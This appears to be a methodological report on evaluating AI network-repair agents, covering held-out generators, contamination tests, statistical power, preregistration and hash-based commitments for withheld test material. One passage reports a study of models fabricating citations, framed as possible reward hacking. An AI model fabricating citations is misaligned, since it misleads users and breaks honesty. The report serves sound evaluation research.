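The final test by Normann and colleagues shows how much this choice can matter. The trained model attempted each of 12 scenarios ten times, with a limit of 20 rounds. Ten scenarios were of kinds it had trained on, but with values it had not seen. Another had no close counterpart in training, though the untrained model could already solve it. The last was of a kind the researchers had deliberately withheld. The model succeeded in all 110 attempts at the first 11 scenarios, so a test that changed only the values would have given it a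 perfect score, but it succeeded in only two of its ten attempts at the last.

This difference is striking, but it comes from ten attempts at one withheld scenario, so it may not hold for other kinds of task. A larger general-purpose model, Gemma 4 31B, solved the same scenario ten times out of ten without any of this training. Normann and colleagues take this to mean that success there depended strongly on what a model had learned earlier. "Held-out" means only that the developers could not practise on the scenario, and a model's earlier training data may still have included a textbook description of the same fault.

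Other studies find anything from substantial transfer to harm. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained agents on four types of simulated household chore and tested them on two others. After standard reinforcement learning, the agents solved 58.1% and 36.0% of tasks in the two withheld types, compared with 42.8% and 21.2% with prompting alone, a gain of about 15 points on each. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), the average gain in unfamiliar environments was only 3.3 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 3.4 for one with 7 billion. Training the larger model in one environment, BabyAI, reduced its score on an online shopping task from 28.6 to 10.3. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) also reports that training on single tasks transfers unevenly to others. The researchers in the network study therefore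 can't predict the held-out scores from the public ones and have good reason to measure them.

Leaking a held-out generator is more serious than leaking a seed, because replacing a generator may take weeks. Even if the code stays secret, a provider that logs 100 configurations from one held-out generator, all with misordered rules, could probably work out the pattern and write its own version. After the first run over the internet, researchers can still use a new seed to produce configurations that the provider has not seen, but they can no longer be sure that the kind of fault is new to the provider.

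A held-out generator may also be less novel than its designers think. If one public generator misorders two filter rules and a held-out one misorders two routing rules, a model may be able to solve the second with the method it learned from the first. One way to check is to run the reference solvers for the eight public generators on the held-out instances. If any solver can repair most of the faults with only small changes to its code, the held-out generator tests little more than whether a model can handle new values.

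The researchers should also choose the four held-out generators at random from the 12. If they pick the four most inventive ones, a lower held-out score may only reflect harder faults. If the kinds of fault differ greatly, they can first group the generators by kind and then draw at random from each group.

### Using fresh seeds to look for a leak

Researchers can use a public generator to test whether a model has memorised particular instances. They choose two sets of seeds, with the same settings for both, and keep one set private. They publish the other along with the files it produces, since a web crawler is far more likely to collect files than to run a generator. They check that current models score about the same on both sets. Once developers have trained new models on newer data, the researchers test those models on both sets too. If a new model does clearly better on the published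 set, it was probably trained on those files.

With 100 published and 100 private instances from each of the eight public generators, and scores around 50%, the standard error of the gap between published and private scores is about √(2 × 0.24 / 800), or 2.4 percentage points, where 0.24 is the variance between instances of one generator (explained below). A gap has to exceed about 5 points to be distinguishable from chance. With only four published and four private instances from each of four generators, the standard error would be 17 points, and the test would detect only very large leaks.

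Even a large test comparing scores on public and private seeds does not detect training on the generator itself. A developer who trains on a million new instances from the generator raises both scores equally, so no gap appears between them. There may also be no gap if the private seed has leaked too, or if the model scores close to 0 or 100% on both sets.

A gap can also have innocent causes when the two sets aren't equivalent or when the model has worked from only one of them. In *ABD*, Batzoglou (2026) gave 11 language models 600 logic puzzles. Each puzzle showed several small artificial worlds in which a general rule had exceptions, and the model had to write one formula that picked out the exceptions in all of them. Batzoglou then tested the formula on five fresh worlds from the same sampler. Claude Opus 4.6's formulas worked on all the visible worlds in 98.8% of the puzzles, but only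 62.2% worked on all the fresh ones. GPT-5.4 fell from 85.2% to 24.8%. The scores dropped even though Batzoglou had made only the visible worlds resistant to shortcuts.

The models wrote formulas that fitted the examples in front of them too closely, and no leak was involved. A repair in the network study could be similarly narrow if it works for the traffic described in the task but blocks everything else. The scoring script should therefore send some traffic that the model has not seen. The researchers should report these failures separately from any evidence of contamination.

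### How large the contamination gap has been

The first well-known measurements used GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In 2024, GSM-Symbolic turned such problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, while GSM1k recreated the benchmark with new problems. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites drops of up to 8% on GSM1k.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) covers 47 public models and four benchmarks, including GSM8K. It compares each original item with a paraphrase that tests the same skill, and also uses newly generated, unpublished equivalents. Contamination raised scores, but mostly by similar amounts, so the order of the models rarely changed.

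The study also fine-tuned 74 copies of a small model on known material, which shows whether such a comparison can detect a leak. *CleanScore* (2026) quotes figures from an experiment of this kind by Xiao and Cheng. The gap in favour of the original items was 0.187 for models trained on the leaked test, −0.012 (practically zero) for models trained only on the legitimate training data, and −0.091 for models trained on the leaked paraphrases. The comparison shows which of two versions a model knows better, so a leak of the private version can hide a leak of the public one.

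Other results on rankings are mixed. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) cites MMLU-CF, a version of the general-knowledge test MMLU rebuilt to try to remove all contamination. Scores fell and rankings changed, but the new questions may also differ in subject and difficulty, which could explain some of that change. *GIM* (2026) found hardly any gap between its public and private items. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimates from the two sets had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model stood out as doing better on the public items. This agrees with Trashchenkov's result on power systems. Both benchmarks were new, so neither result shows what happens after several years of exposure.

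On this evidence, contamination is a bigger threat to the claim that model A can repair 70% of network faults than to the claim that A is better than B. Dual-use evaluations often depend on the first kind of claim, because people want to know whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous. An inflated score could make a harmless model look dangerous.

Rewording a benchmark's items is unlikely to protect it much from contamination. *CleanScore* cites a test of 20 ways to update a benchmark, using five evaluation sets and ten models. None of the updates that preserved the items' meaning significantly improved resistance to contamination across all the benchmarks. A seed that changes only the names in a configuration may do little better.

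### How many generators and how many instances

Some kinds of fault are harder for a model than others, so its long-run score varies from one generator to the next. Let *s_g* be the standard deviation of those scores between generators, and *s_i*² the variance between instances from the same generator. With *G* generators and *n* instances from each, the squared standard error of the model's mean score is

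SE² = s_g²/G + s_i²/(Gn)

More instances reduce only the second term. The first can only shrink if there are more generators.

Suppose a model's mean score is 0.5 and *s_g* is 0.10, so that most kinds of fault have scores between about 0.4 and 0.6. Pass-or-fail results with a mean of 0.5 have a total variance of 0.25. The variance between generators is 0.10², or 0.01, which leaves 0.24 for *s_i*².

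| Generators | Instances from each | Total instances | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 0.070 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.051 |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 0.035 |
| 16 | 100 | 1,600 | 0.028 |

With 400 instances from four generators, the standard error is 0.056. Using ten times as many instances from the same generators lowers it by only half a percentage point, and no number of instances can bring it below 0.05. Spreading the 400 instances over 16 generators lowers it to 0.035.

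If writing one generator takes *c* times the resources of running one instance, the most efficient number of instances per generator is √(c × s_i²/s_g²). With the values above and *c* = 400, this is 98, so the study's 100 instances per generator are reasonable if *c* is about 400. If *c* is higher, more instances per generator are worth running, but they can't replace additional generators.

The value of 0.10 for *s_g* is an assumption and may be too low. Normann and colleagues' model scored 100% on 11 of its 12 final scenarios and 20% on the other, which gives a standard deviation of 0.23. With that spread, the mean score across four generators would have a standard error of at least 0.115. The researchers can roughly estimate *s_g* from the eight public generators before the final evaluation, although scores on the held-out kinds may vary more.

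The standard error of 2.5 percentage points for 400 instances in section 1 applies to claims about the four generators themselves. For claims about network faults in general, the standard error is 5.6 points, and the confidence interval is wider still because the researchers have to estimate the spread from only four scores. A 95% interval normally extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean, but with four generators the multiplier is 3.18, so a score of 50% would have an interval from about 32% to 68%. This interval also assumes that the four are a random sample of all network faults, but they are faults that the researchers happened to think of.

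Comparing public with held-out generators is imprecise for the same reason. With eight public generators, four held-out ones and 100 instances of each, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.01 × (1/8 + 1/4) + 0.24 × (1/800 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.068

The gap would have to exceed about 13 points to be convincing, and more if the researchers also have to estimate *s_g*. The fresh-seed test could detect 5 points because it used the same generators on both sides, so their differences in difficulty cancelled out. Comparing generators is less sensitive, but it can show the effect of practice, which the fresh-seed test misses.

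If the researchers chose the four held-out generators at random, they can also test the gap without assuming a value for *s_g*. They calculate the gap for each of the 495 ways to choose four generators out of 12, then count how many of these gaps are at least as large as the real one. If the real gap is the largest, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 495. To allow for differences in difficulty, they can subtract the gap of an older model whose training ended before the public generators appeared.

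### Comparing two models on the same instances

The study's main question is whether model A is better than model B, so the researchers should give both models the same instances and compare their results on each one. A hard configuration lowers both scores, so its difficulty has little effect on the difference between them.

Suppose A repairs 212 of the 400 held-out configurations and B repairs 188, a lead of 6 points. If the models had worked on separate sets of 400, the standard error of the lead would be about 3.5 points, and the lead could easily be luck. When they work on the same set, both succeed or both fail on most configurations, and only the remaining ones help show which model is better. If A alone repairs 52 configurations and B alone repairs 28, the standard error is only 2.2 points.

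McNemar's test uses only those 80 configurations. If A and B were equally good, each configuration would have a 50% chance of going to A, and a split at least as uneven as 52 to 28 would occur about 1% of the time. Kim and colleagues use the test with runs matched by model, task and seed, and *AgentFairBench* uses it for its paired comparisons.

The result is good evidence that A beats B on these four generators. Whether it is also evidence that A is better at network faults in general depends on how consistent A's lead is across the generators. Suppose A leads by 13, 9 and 3 points on three of them and trails by 1 point on the fourth. Treating those as four observations gives a mean lead of 6 points with a standard error of 3.1. The 95% interval runs from −4 to 16, so the researchers can't rule out that B would do better on a different set of faults.

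Leading on all four generators would not by itself show that one model is better, either. If the two models were equally good overall and each were equally likely to lead on any generator, the probability that one of them would lead on all four is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 8. With six generators, the probability falls to about 3%. A test that counts only which model led on each generator therefore needs at least six generators to reach the usual 5% threshold. A test that uses the size of the leads can reach it with four if the leads are large and similar.

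With four held-out generators, the researchers can compare A and B precisely on the four kinds of fault those generators produce. They can also detect a collapse on unpractised kinds, like the one Normann and colleagues found, if it affects most of the four. They can't precisely estimate how well either model repairs network faults in general, or rank the models in general from a lead of a few points. They should report the score for each held-out generator as well as the average. If they want to make the broader claim, they should spend their remaining budget writing more generators.

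## Preregistering the evaluation

A reader who has the code and seeds of the eight public generators can rebuild 800 of the network study's instances exactly, but can't tell from these files how the researchers arrived at the test they report. The published generators would be the same if the researchers had tried six prompts and kept the one that suited model A, cut the limit on tool calls when model B began to catch up, or decided after seeing the scores that refusals shouldn't count.

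A preregistration records these choices in a public registry, such as the Open Science Framework (OSF), so that readers can later compare them with the published study. Clinical trials have long had to be registered, and psychologists adopted the practice after many findings in their field failed to replicate. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites a 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results but only 36% of the replications did. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with registration curbing selective reporting, though researchers who register may also be more careful in other ways.

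### Choices that leave no trace

Vaccaro's ICML paper is about experiments in which AI agents replace human participants, but most of it applies to any test of an agent. It lists 31 choices that a researcher can adjust until the wanted result appears, and sorts them into seven groups. Each group has a counterpart in the network study.

| Group | Some of the choices | How they could favour model A |
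|---|---|---|
| Model | Version, sampling settings, inference budget | Trying three versions of B and reporting the weakest |
| Tools and environment | Memory, tools, batching of requests | Adding a tool that only A uses well |
| Prompt | Wording, examples, order of instructions | Keeping the one prompt of six that suits A |
| Design | Tasks, items, samples per condition | Dropping a generator on which B did well |
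| Responses | Parsing, refusals, retries | Retrying A's malformed answers but not B's |
| Analysis | Outcome, statistical test, exclusions | Switching from complete repairs to the share of checks passed |
| Reporting | Unreported pilots, hypotheses written afterwards | Leaving out a trial run that B won |

A single scoring choice can reverse the result. Suppose model A refuses 40 of the 400 held-out instances and repairs 188 of the rest, while model B refuses none and repairs 200. If the researchers count refusals as failures, B wins 50% to 47%. If they exclude refusals, A wins 52% to 50%. Both rules are defensible, so researchers who choose between them after seeing the scores can pick the winner.

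To show how far such choices can move a result, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. The simulation ran every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the true value, three ways of mentioning the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, 2,430 versions in all. Each version produced an index that is zero when the anchor has no effect and typically lies between 0.3 and 0.6 for people. The results ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, and could even pick three models from different families that appear to confirm the finding.

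Vaccaro presents the simulation only as an illustration. Some of the spread is probably real, since the nine models and five questions may well differ in how strongly they show the effect, so the full range overstates what a researcher could do with one model and one question. But a reader of a single published result cannot tell where in the range it came from.

Some researchers doubt that registration is worth the trouble when experiments are cheap. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who write that when a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to search through many versions of an experiment. The expense of recruiting people limits how many versions anyone tries, whereas a researcher can try hundreds of prompts in an afternoon.

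A related objection is that publishing the code already lets anyone check the work. Readers can use the code to repeat the final version, and a determined reader could also try other prompts. Vaccaro answers that the code omits the abandoned versions, and that reviewers with limited time and money rarely look for them. Both objections are weakest for the most important part of the network study, because outsiders can't rerun the four held-out generators at all, however little it would cost.

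### What to write down

Vaccaro offers a template for registering such experiments. Researchers record the exact model identifiers rather than a name like "GPT-4", the date of access, the sampling settings, the limits on tokens, time and retries, and the full text of every prompt. They also state which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory. Before the experiment, they choose the outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting the result for each hypothesis, and decide how to handle refused, malformed or filtered answers.

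Two of the fields allow adjustment. In a staged design, researchers may change the experiment after a pilot, but only by rules they wrote beforehand. For example, they might supply more context if pilot accuracy is below 20% and switch to harder items if it is above 90%. For robustness checks, they list every prompt, model or setting they will vary and then report all the results. Reporting all three planned models gives stronger evidence than running six and reporting only the three that worked.

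The template also asks how many prompts the researchers tried in pilots, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. This is Vaccaro's answer to the objection that people can explore in secret and then register whatever worked. It relies on honesty, because someone who hides 15 discarded prompts can also leave them off the form, although making a false statement about them on a public record is riskier than not mentioning them.

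*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a safeguard that depends less on the researcher's honesty. The researcher registers the whole procedure, along with a rule for which future models are eligible, and then runs it on the first eligible model released afterwards. The researcher can't tune a prompt to that model in advance because it doesn't exist yet. The paper tests this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the right answer was always no. In the other, models compared food diaries from consecutive days with no intervention between them, so the second day should have had fewer calories about half the time.

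Across 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, about 73% of the setups that produced a false finding on one model failed to produce it on the next. In a preregistered trial on a newly released model, six of seven failed. Preregistration therefore gives substantial but incomplete protection, and these figures may overstate it. In the diary task, a setup counted as producing a false finding if the model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. A model guessing at random would do that about three times in ten, so some of the findings that vanished may have been luck. Thomas and colleagues chose this low threshold to catch small shifts, and they also report results for other thresholds.

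The network study compares two existing models, but it could also include the first eligible successor to each under the same conditions. The researchers can also draw the root seed for the 400 held-out instances after they lodge the plan. Before then, they could have practised on other instances from the same generators, but not on those 400.

### A plan for the network study

The researchers should pilot on the eight public generators and register the evaluation before testing either model on a held-out one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, calls for publicly recording the design even earlier, before developers build the evaluation. In this study, that would stop the researchers from writing 20 generators and keeping the 12 they liked.

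The plan itself can be short:

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Model A repairs more of the held-out instances than model B. |
| Material | Four held-out generators, drawn at random from the 12, with 100 instances each. |
| Models | One dated version of each, by its full identifier, with all sampling settings. |
| Prompt | The attached text, identical for both models. |
| Attempts and budget | One attempt per instance, with at most 40 tool calls and 200,000 tokens, and no internet access. |
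| Primary score | The share of the 400 instances on which the repaired configuration passes every check. |
| Refusals | Failures in the primary score, with a separate count for each model. |
| Crashes | If the log shows one of the listed faults in the provider's service or the test environment, up to two reruns with the same settings, then a failure. Running out of budget is a failure, with no rerun. |
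| Decision threshold | A is better on these four kinds of fault if it leads and a two-sided exact McNemar test gives p below 0.05. Otherwise, the study has not separated the models. |
| Robustness | The same 800 runs with each of two other attached prompts, reported whatever they show. |
| Stopping rule | Exactly 2,400 runs, apart from the permitted reruns. Nobody computes a score until the last one has finished. |
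| End of the final evaluation | The researchers lodge the complete file of results with the registry. |

The rule for crashes depends on the error log rather than the answer, because researchers who may rerun "obvious glitches" will notice more of them in the model they expect to win. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a study of autonomous research agents, uses a simple version of the stopping rule, in which every run counts once the start message is sent and nobody may exclude or repeat a run after seeing its result. The last row sets when the final evaluation ends, and therefore how long the researchers must keep secret what they promised to withhold until then. If the evaluation ends only when they feel they have finished, they can always find a reason for one more run.

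Before they register the plan, the researchers should check how likely the test is to detect a difference between the models. If A alone repairs 13% of the instances and B alone repairs 7%, the test will reach its threshold about 70% of the time. If the split is 12% to 8%, it will do so less than 40% of the time, and failing to reach the threshold would be weak evidence that the models are equally good.

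### When the claim is that an ability is absent

The plan above suits a comparison, where it matters most that both models get the same treatment. But a dual-use evaluation often has to support the claim that a model can't do something dangerous. The main threat to that claim is *under-elicitation*, where the test draws out less than the model can do. A vague prompt, a missing tool or a tight budget lowers the score, and a low score is then taken as evidence that the model lacks the capability. Vaccaro points out that more tokens, turns or tool calls can change the strategies an agent adopts as well as its average score.

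Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to 12 openly available models under four prompts. Among models that had been further trained to act as assistants, about 34% of answers to the plain question contained a fabricated citation, compared with about 74% when the prompt asked for citations. Testing only the plain prompt would have seriously underestimated the problem.

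The untrained models fabricated far less, partly because they rarely cited anything. One gave a citation in only 5% of its answers, so Naboulsi does not treat their low rates as restraint. Similarly, a model that never opens a configuration file has not shown that it can't find the fault.

A weak test is still weak after it is preregistered, so a plan meant to support a claim that a model lacks a capability needs a minimum standard of effort. A staged rule can set that minimum. The researchers could double the limit on tool calls, starting from 20, until a further doubling raises the score on the public generators by less than two points. They could also write ten prompts and commit to using the one that scores highest. That choice would be suspect if they wanted to show that the model was capable, but here it works against their claim.

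If a model fails on all 400 instances, its success rate per attempt could still be as high as 0.75% at 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who tried 100 times would succeed at least once about half the time, assuming the attempts are independent. An attacker who can see when an attempt has worked may need only one success, so this rate could matter for misuse even though it is too low to be useful to a defender who needs a reliable tool.

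Refusals also need different treatment in the comparison and in a claim of absence. They count as failures in the comparison, because a model that refuses has not repaired the network, but they are not evidence that it couldn't have. If a model refuses 40 of the 400 instances and fails on the rest, the plan for a claim of absence should treat its success rate as possibly 10% or more, unless the developer supplies a version that doesn't refuse.

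### Changing the plan in public

Research plans usually change, and some researchers worry that registration will tie them to analyses they later recognise as poor. Vaccaro accepts that this can happen, but would let researchers change their plans if they disclose and justify the changes, and report unexpected findings as exploratory. How much a change weakens a result depends largely on what the researchers knew when they made the change.

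Naboulsi froze and hashed the 900 questions before querying any model, and registered the study on OSF five days later. His log lists 14 amendments, each with its date and the evidence he had at the time. The first, made two days before registration, replaced 45 legal questions that were too recent for a fair test. He had not yet collected any answers, and he kept the original file with its own hash so that anyone with both files can compare them.

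The tenth amendment was riskier. Asking for citations might increase fabrication just because it produces longer answers, so Naboulsi had included a prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. His plan covered what he would conclude if the citation prompt produced a higher fabrication rate than the long-answer prompt, or about the same rate, but not a lower one. An exploratory run on a different model then pointed to a lower rate. Two rounds of critical review rejected his first draft of a rule for that case, under which the hypothesis would have survived any result. In the final version, a rate at least five points lower counted against the hypothesis. He also had to specify the formula for the difference, because the exploratory data gave −2 points under one calculation and −7 under another. In the main study, the citation prompt produced a rate 28 points higher, or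 13 under the registered scoring procedure, so the new rule did not apply.

Naboulsi made one later change after getting a main result. The plan listed 23 models, enough for a 97.5% chance of detecting one of the predicted effects, but he ran only 12, which reduced the chance to 73%. He found no effect. He then added three more of the listed models under a rule he had fixed before running them, which raised the chance to 83%, and again found none. This sequence is less trustworthy than a study that ran all 23 at once, but readers can use the record to judge by how much.

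Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, show both the benefit and the drawback of keeping to a plan. They wanted to use a language model to judge half-finished solutions to arithmetic problems, but first required it to pass a stability test. In one version, it ranked ten candidate solutions, and at least a day later it received 100 identical requests. The plan required the full ranking to match in 99% of cases, but it matched in only 78%. On the same data, the match rate would have been 95% if they had compared only the top choice, and 98.6% if they had compared the candidates in pairs. If they had been free to choose the measure afterwards, they could have called the judge almost perfectly stable, but they kept to the plan and reported a failure.

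But the judge could not have met the threshold. When they later repeated the requests several times in one day, the rankings matched only about 80% of the time. They estimate that a pilot of about a thousand calls, 2% of what they used, would have revealed this. They advise measuring the noise first, then simulating how often a sound instrument and a faulty one would pass, and only then fixing the threshold. The network study can do this on its public generators.

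Zhu and Zhang also disclose that they froze part of their second campaign after they had two development results. They therefore never describe that campaign as fully preregistered, although they fixed the replay test before running it. They keep a register of 11 exclusions with the reason for each. In one, 40 of 80 tasks contained duplicate candidates, so they discarded all 160 solutions generated in that round. In another, two copies of a program had written to the same folder, so they voided the day's 385 requests and reran the test later.

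Other records are shorter but still useful. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) logs a change in its main statistical method and discloses that the second phase reused 600 items from the main dataset, although the plan called for fresh data. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* registered five runs, excluding the pilot, but changed the plan after three results were known to count the pilot as the first run. Readers can discount these results only because the original plans are on record. The network study should log its changes as Naboulsi does and report the result of the registered analysis next to any amended one.

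### When the plan itself is sensitive

Publishing the full plan for the network study would reveal the four held-out kinds of fault, and developers could immediately practise on them. In a study of realistic hospital networks, the plan might also help an attacker. The researchers can split the plan into a public summary and a sealed part. The summary would contain everything in the table above except any prompts that hint at the faults. The sealed part would contain those prompts, the descriptions of the faults, the reference solvers and any pilot results that reveal the faults.

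Researchers can deposit the sealed part of the preregistration with a registry that allows an embargo, which keeps it closed until a set date. The researchers then can't quietly lose the text, but they have to trust the registry with the secret. Alternatively, they can keep the file themselves and publish its hash. Nobody else needs to see the text in that case, but readers depend on the researchers to preserve the exact file and eventually show it.

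Both 2026 studies withheld some material and hashed it. Zhu and Zhang restrict access to the raw responses from AI providers but publish the hash of every restricted file. Naboulsi published only two sets of 50 questions, to keep the rest out of future training data, and offers reviewers the full set to check against its hash. The models often repeated the question in their answers, so in the public files he replaced any passage of 40 or more characters that matched a withheld question with a placeholder of equal length. His two main analyses still give the same results because they use only the length of an answer's text, but two others need the original wording. The network study will have the same problem, since a model repairing a configuration usually quotes it.

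Sealing part of a plan gives researchers back some of the freedom that registration was meant to remove. They could seal five plans and later open the one that fits their results, so the public summary should state that there is only one sealed plan and include its hash. Until the sealed part is opened, readers can't tell whether it contradicts the summary or leaves the scoring vague. The researchers can ask an outsider bound to secrecy to read both parts before the final evaluation and publicly confirm that the two are consistent.

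## Proving later that the withheld material was not changed

Section 4 suggested drawing the root seed for the 400 held-out instances after lodging the plan, but readers can't tell whether the researchers drew it once or ten times. Suppose they try ten root seeds, run model A on all ten sets of instances and report the best score. The generators stay the same, so the ten scores differ only by luck. With the variance of 0.24 from section 3, the standard error of each score is

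√(0.24 / 400) ≈ 0.0245, or 2.45 percentage points

The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best of ten scores is therefore about 1.54 × 2.45 ≈ 3.8 points too high, so a model that solves half of such instances in the long run appears to solve nearly 54%. If the researchers instead keep the seed that gives model A its largest lead over model B, and the two models are equally good but disagree on 80 of the 400 instances, A will appear to be about 3.4 points better.

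Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, measured a similar effect while developing a program that picks out research topics about to grow. The best combination of methods, chosen after seeing its score, found 88 successes, compared with 82 when the same procedure was run blind.

The researchers could also edit a held-out generator after the run, for example by removing a setting on which A did badly. Outsiders wouldn't notice, because they haven't seen the code. A commitment rules out such edits, and combined with public random numbers, it also rules out choosing seeds that give favorable results.

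### Fixing the material with a hash

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) requires two properties of a commitment. It must be *hiding*, meaning that it leaks nothing about the secret, and *binding*, meaning that nobody can feasibly open it to two different versions. The researchers in the network study can get both from an ordinary hash function:

1. Put the code of the four held-out generators, their dependencies, the root seed, the reference solvers and the scoring script into one archive file.
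2. Draw a salt, which here means 32 random bytes, and keep it secret.
3. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the salt followed by the archive, and publish the result in the preregistration.
4. Obtain a timestamp for the hash from an independent service.
5. After the final evaluation, give the archive and the salt to whoever is to check them. That person recomputes the hash, compares it with the published one, rebuilds the 400 instances and rescores the stored answers.

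The binding property comes from the hash function. To swap the archive, the researchers would need two versions with the same hash. Finding such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second.

Rebuilding the instances in step 5 is as important as comparing the hashes, because a matching hash shows that the archive is the original, but not that the models worked on its contents. *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark of whether language models can identify the limits of their knowledge, linked the answers to the test set by accepting a file of raw answers only if it carried the hash of the frozen test set and covered exactly the same questions.

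The archive has to include everything that could change a score. Before scoring the test, *Know2Guess* hashed the data files, the prompt and model settings, the list of experiments, the grader, and the code that built the items, ran the models and combined the results. If the network study left out the scoring script, its researchers could later relax a check that B passed and A failed, and the hash would still match.

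If the researchers publish only a single hash of all the withheld material, they must reveal all of it to prove that any part is unchanged. Gracia's later lists of topics avoid this by giving each entry its own 16-byte salt and hash, and by including one hash of the whole list of hashes. Gracia can then reveal one prediction and keep the others secret. The network study should likewise commit to each held-out generator separately, since the researchers may want to release a harmless one years before a more sensitive one.

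Material that nobody tampered with can still fail the check because of a small accident. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, describes a replay that failed because Windows had stored the line endings of some files differently from the version-control system. He had to recover the scores from the stored responses. The researchers should therefore keep the archive as a single file that no program will convert automatically. They also need to keep the salt safe, because without it nobody can recompute the hash, and outsiders can't tell whether the salt was really lost or the researchers are hiding a change.

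### Why a bare seed is not hidden

If the generator is public and only a 32-bit seed is secret, publishing a hash of the seed, rather than of the archive, gives the seed away. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible seeds, and anyone can hash them until one matches. At 10 million hashes a second, a modest rate for one computer, trying them all takes about seven minutes. A developer could then build the whole test before the final evaluation.

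A secret 32-byte salt stops the search, because the attacker would have to guess the salt as well. The seed still has to be long, for the reason given in section 2.

A long secret gives no protection if its value is predictable. In his experiments on whether Claude Opus 5 adopts false claims, Bronder committed to private seeds before contacting the provider and revealed them after the runs. A fault in the script that generated the seed for one run set it to 32 zero bytes, which is 256 bits long but among the first values an attacker would try. Connection failures had already stopped that run, so no results depended on the seed. Bronder closed the run and registered a replacement with a fresh seed. The researchers in the network study should look at their secret before they commit to it.

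### Showing when the commitment was made

A hash on the researchers' own website proves little about when it was posted, since they can edit the page. Registries such as OSF attach a date and don't allow later changes. Researchers can also timestamp the hash of any file. Under the RFC 3161 standard, a timestamping authority signs the hash together with the current time. OpenTimestamps instead anchors the hash in the Bitcoin blockchain, so nobody has to trust a single authority. With either method, only the hash leaves the researchers' computer.

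Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, used both of these in a trial to test whether a prompt's layout makes two language models write more similar programs. He sealed the introduction, methods and analysis plan before the trial and later published them unaltered, including three statements that had since become false. The hypothesis failed, and because the text was sealed, readers can easily see that he had not softened the criteria.

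Xiao (2026), in *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning*, hashed the decision rules, thresholds and analysis scripts in two stages, each before the corresponding data existed. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of what AI models learn about fluids, the code opened the later experiments' sealed test sets only if the named preregistration was already in the repository and unmodified. Researchers who control the code could remove this check, so it is better at preventing their mistakes than at preventing deliberate tampering.

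A timestamp fixes whatever file the researchers submit, even if it's the wrong one. Cochran (2026) locked his plan for *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases*, then uploaded an older draft to OSF from a stale working copy. The draft called for 1,440 runs and the locked plan for 960, and OSF doesn't allow a correction. He disclosed the mistake and deposited the right version elsewhere, but the OSF registration still contains a plan he didn't follow. Downloading the registered file and checking its hash against the locked plan's takes a minute, ideally before the registration becomes final.

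Cochran also withheld 40 reference answers and the question set, and registered a manifest of their hashes so that readers could verify that nobody had edited them. Readers can't do that until someone gives them the files. They can't yet check Bronder's openings either, because his raw responses and preregistrations are still in a private archive. A commitment does little to bind the people who made it if nobody ever opens it, so the network study's plan should name a date for opening it or a person who will check it in private.

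### Letting a public beacon choose the seed

Even with timestamps, the researchers could try ten seeds in June, pick the best and commit to it in July. The archive's date would still be genuine, and the hash would match. Preventing this requires a seed that depends on something that didn't exist when they made the commitment.

A *public randomness beacon* provides this by publishing a fresh random value at regular intervals. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) describes an ideal beacon as one whose values nobody can predict or manipulate and whose operator doesn't generate them long in advance. NIST runs a beacon that publishes one value, called a pulse, every minute. The researchers could state in their preregistration that they will use the pulse for noon next Tuesday as the root seed.

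A public randomness beacon would be enough if the result didn't have to stay secret. Panossian used the NIST beacon to decide which prompts got which layout. He timestamped the sealed plan, waited for the specific pulse due two hours after a reference pulse, and hashed that pulse together with the plan's hash. The first 16 bits of the new hash determined the assignment. If the program had failed to fetch the pulse or verify its signature, the trial would have stopped, with no second pulse and no redraw.

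In the network study, a root seed that comes from the beacon alone would be a disaster for any public generator. Everyone would learn the seed at noon on Tuesday, and a developer could build all the instances, with answers, before the researchers had run the first one. The seed must therefore also depend on a secret:

root seed = SHA-256(*k* ‖ *v*)

Here *k* is a random 32-byte key that gointo the committed archive in place of the root seed, *v* is the beacon's value, and ‖ means concatenation. The researchers can't steer the seed because they fixed *k* before *v* existed. Outsiders, including the beacon's operator, can't compute the seed because they don't know *k*. When the researchers reveal *k*, anyone can look up *v* and confirm the seed. The held-out generators need the key too, in case their code leaks during the study.

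The timestamp gives the latest date at which the researchers could have written the generators. A reader who checks the seed against the beacon also learns that nobody tested a model on these instances before Tuesday noon, because the instances didn't exist until then.

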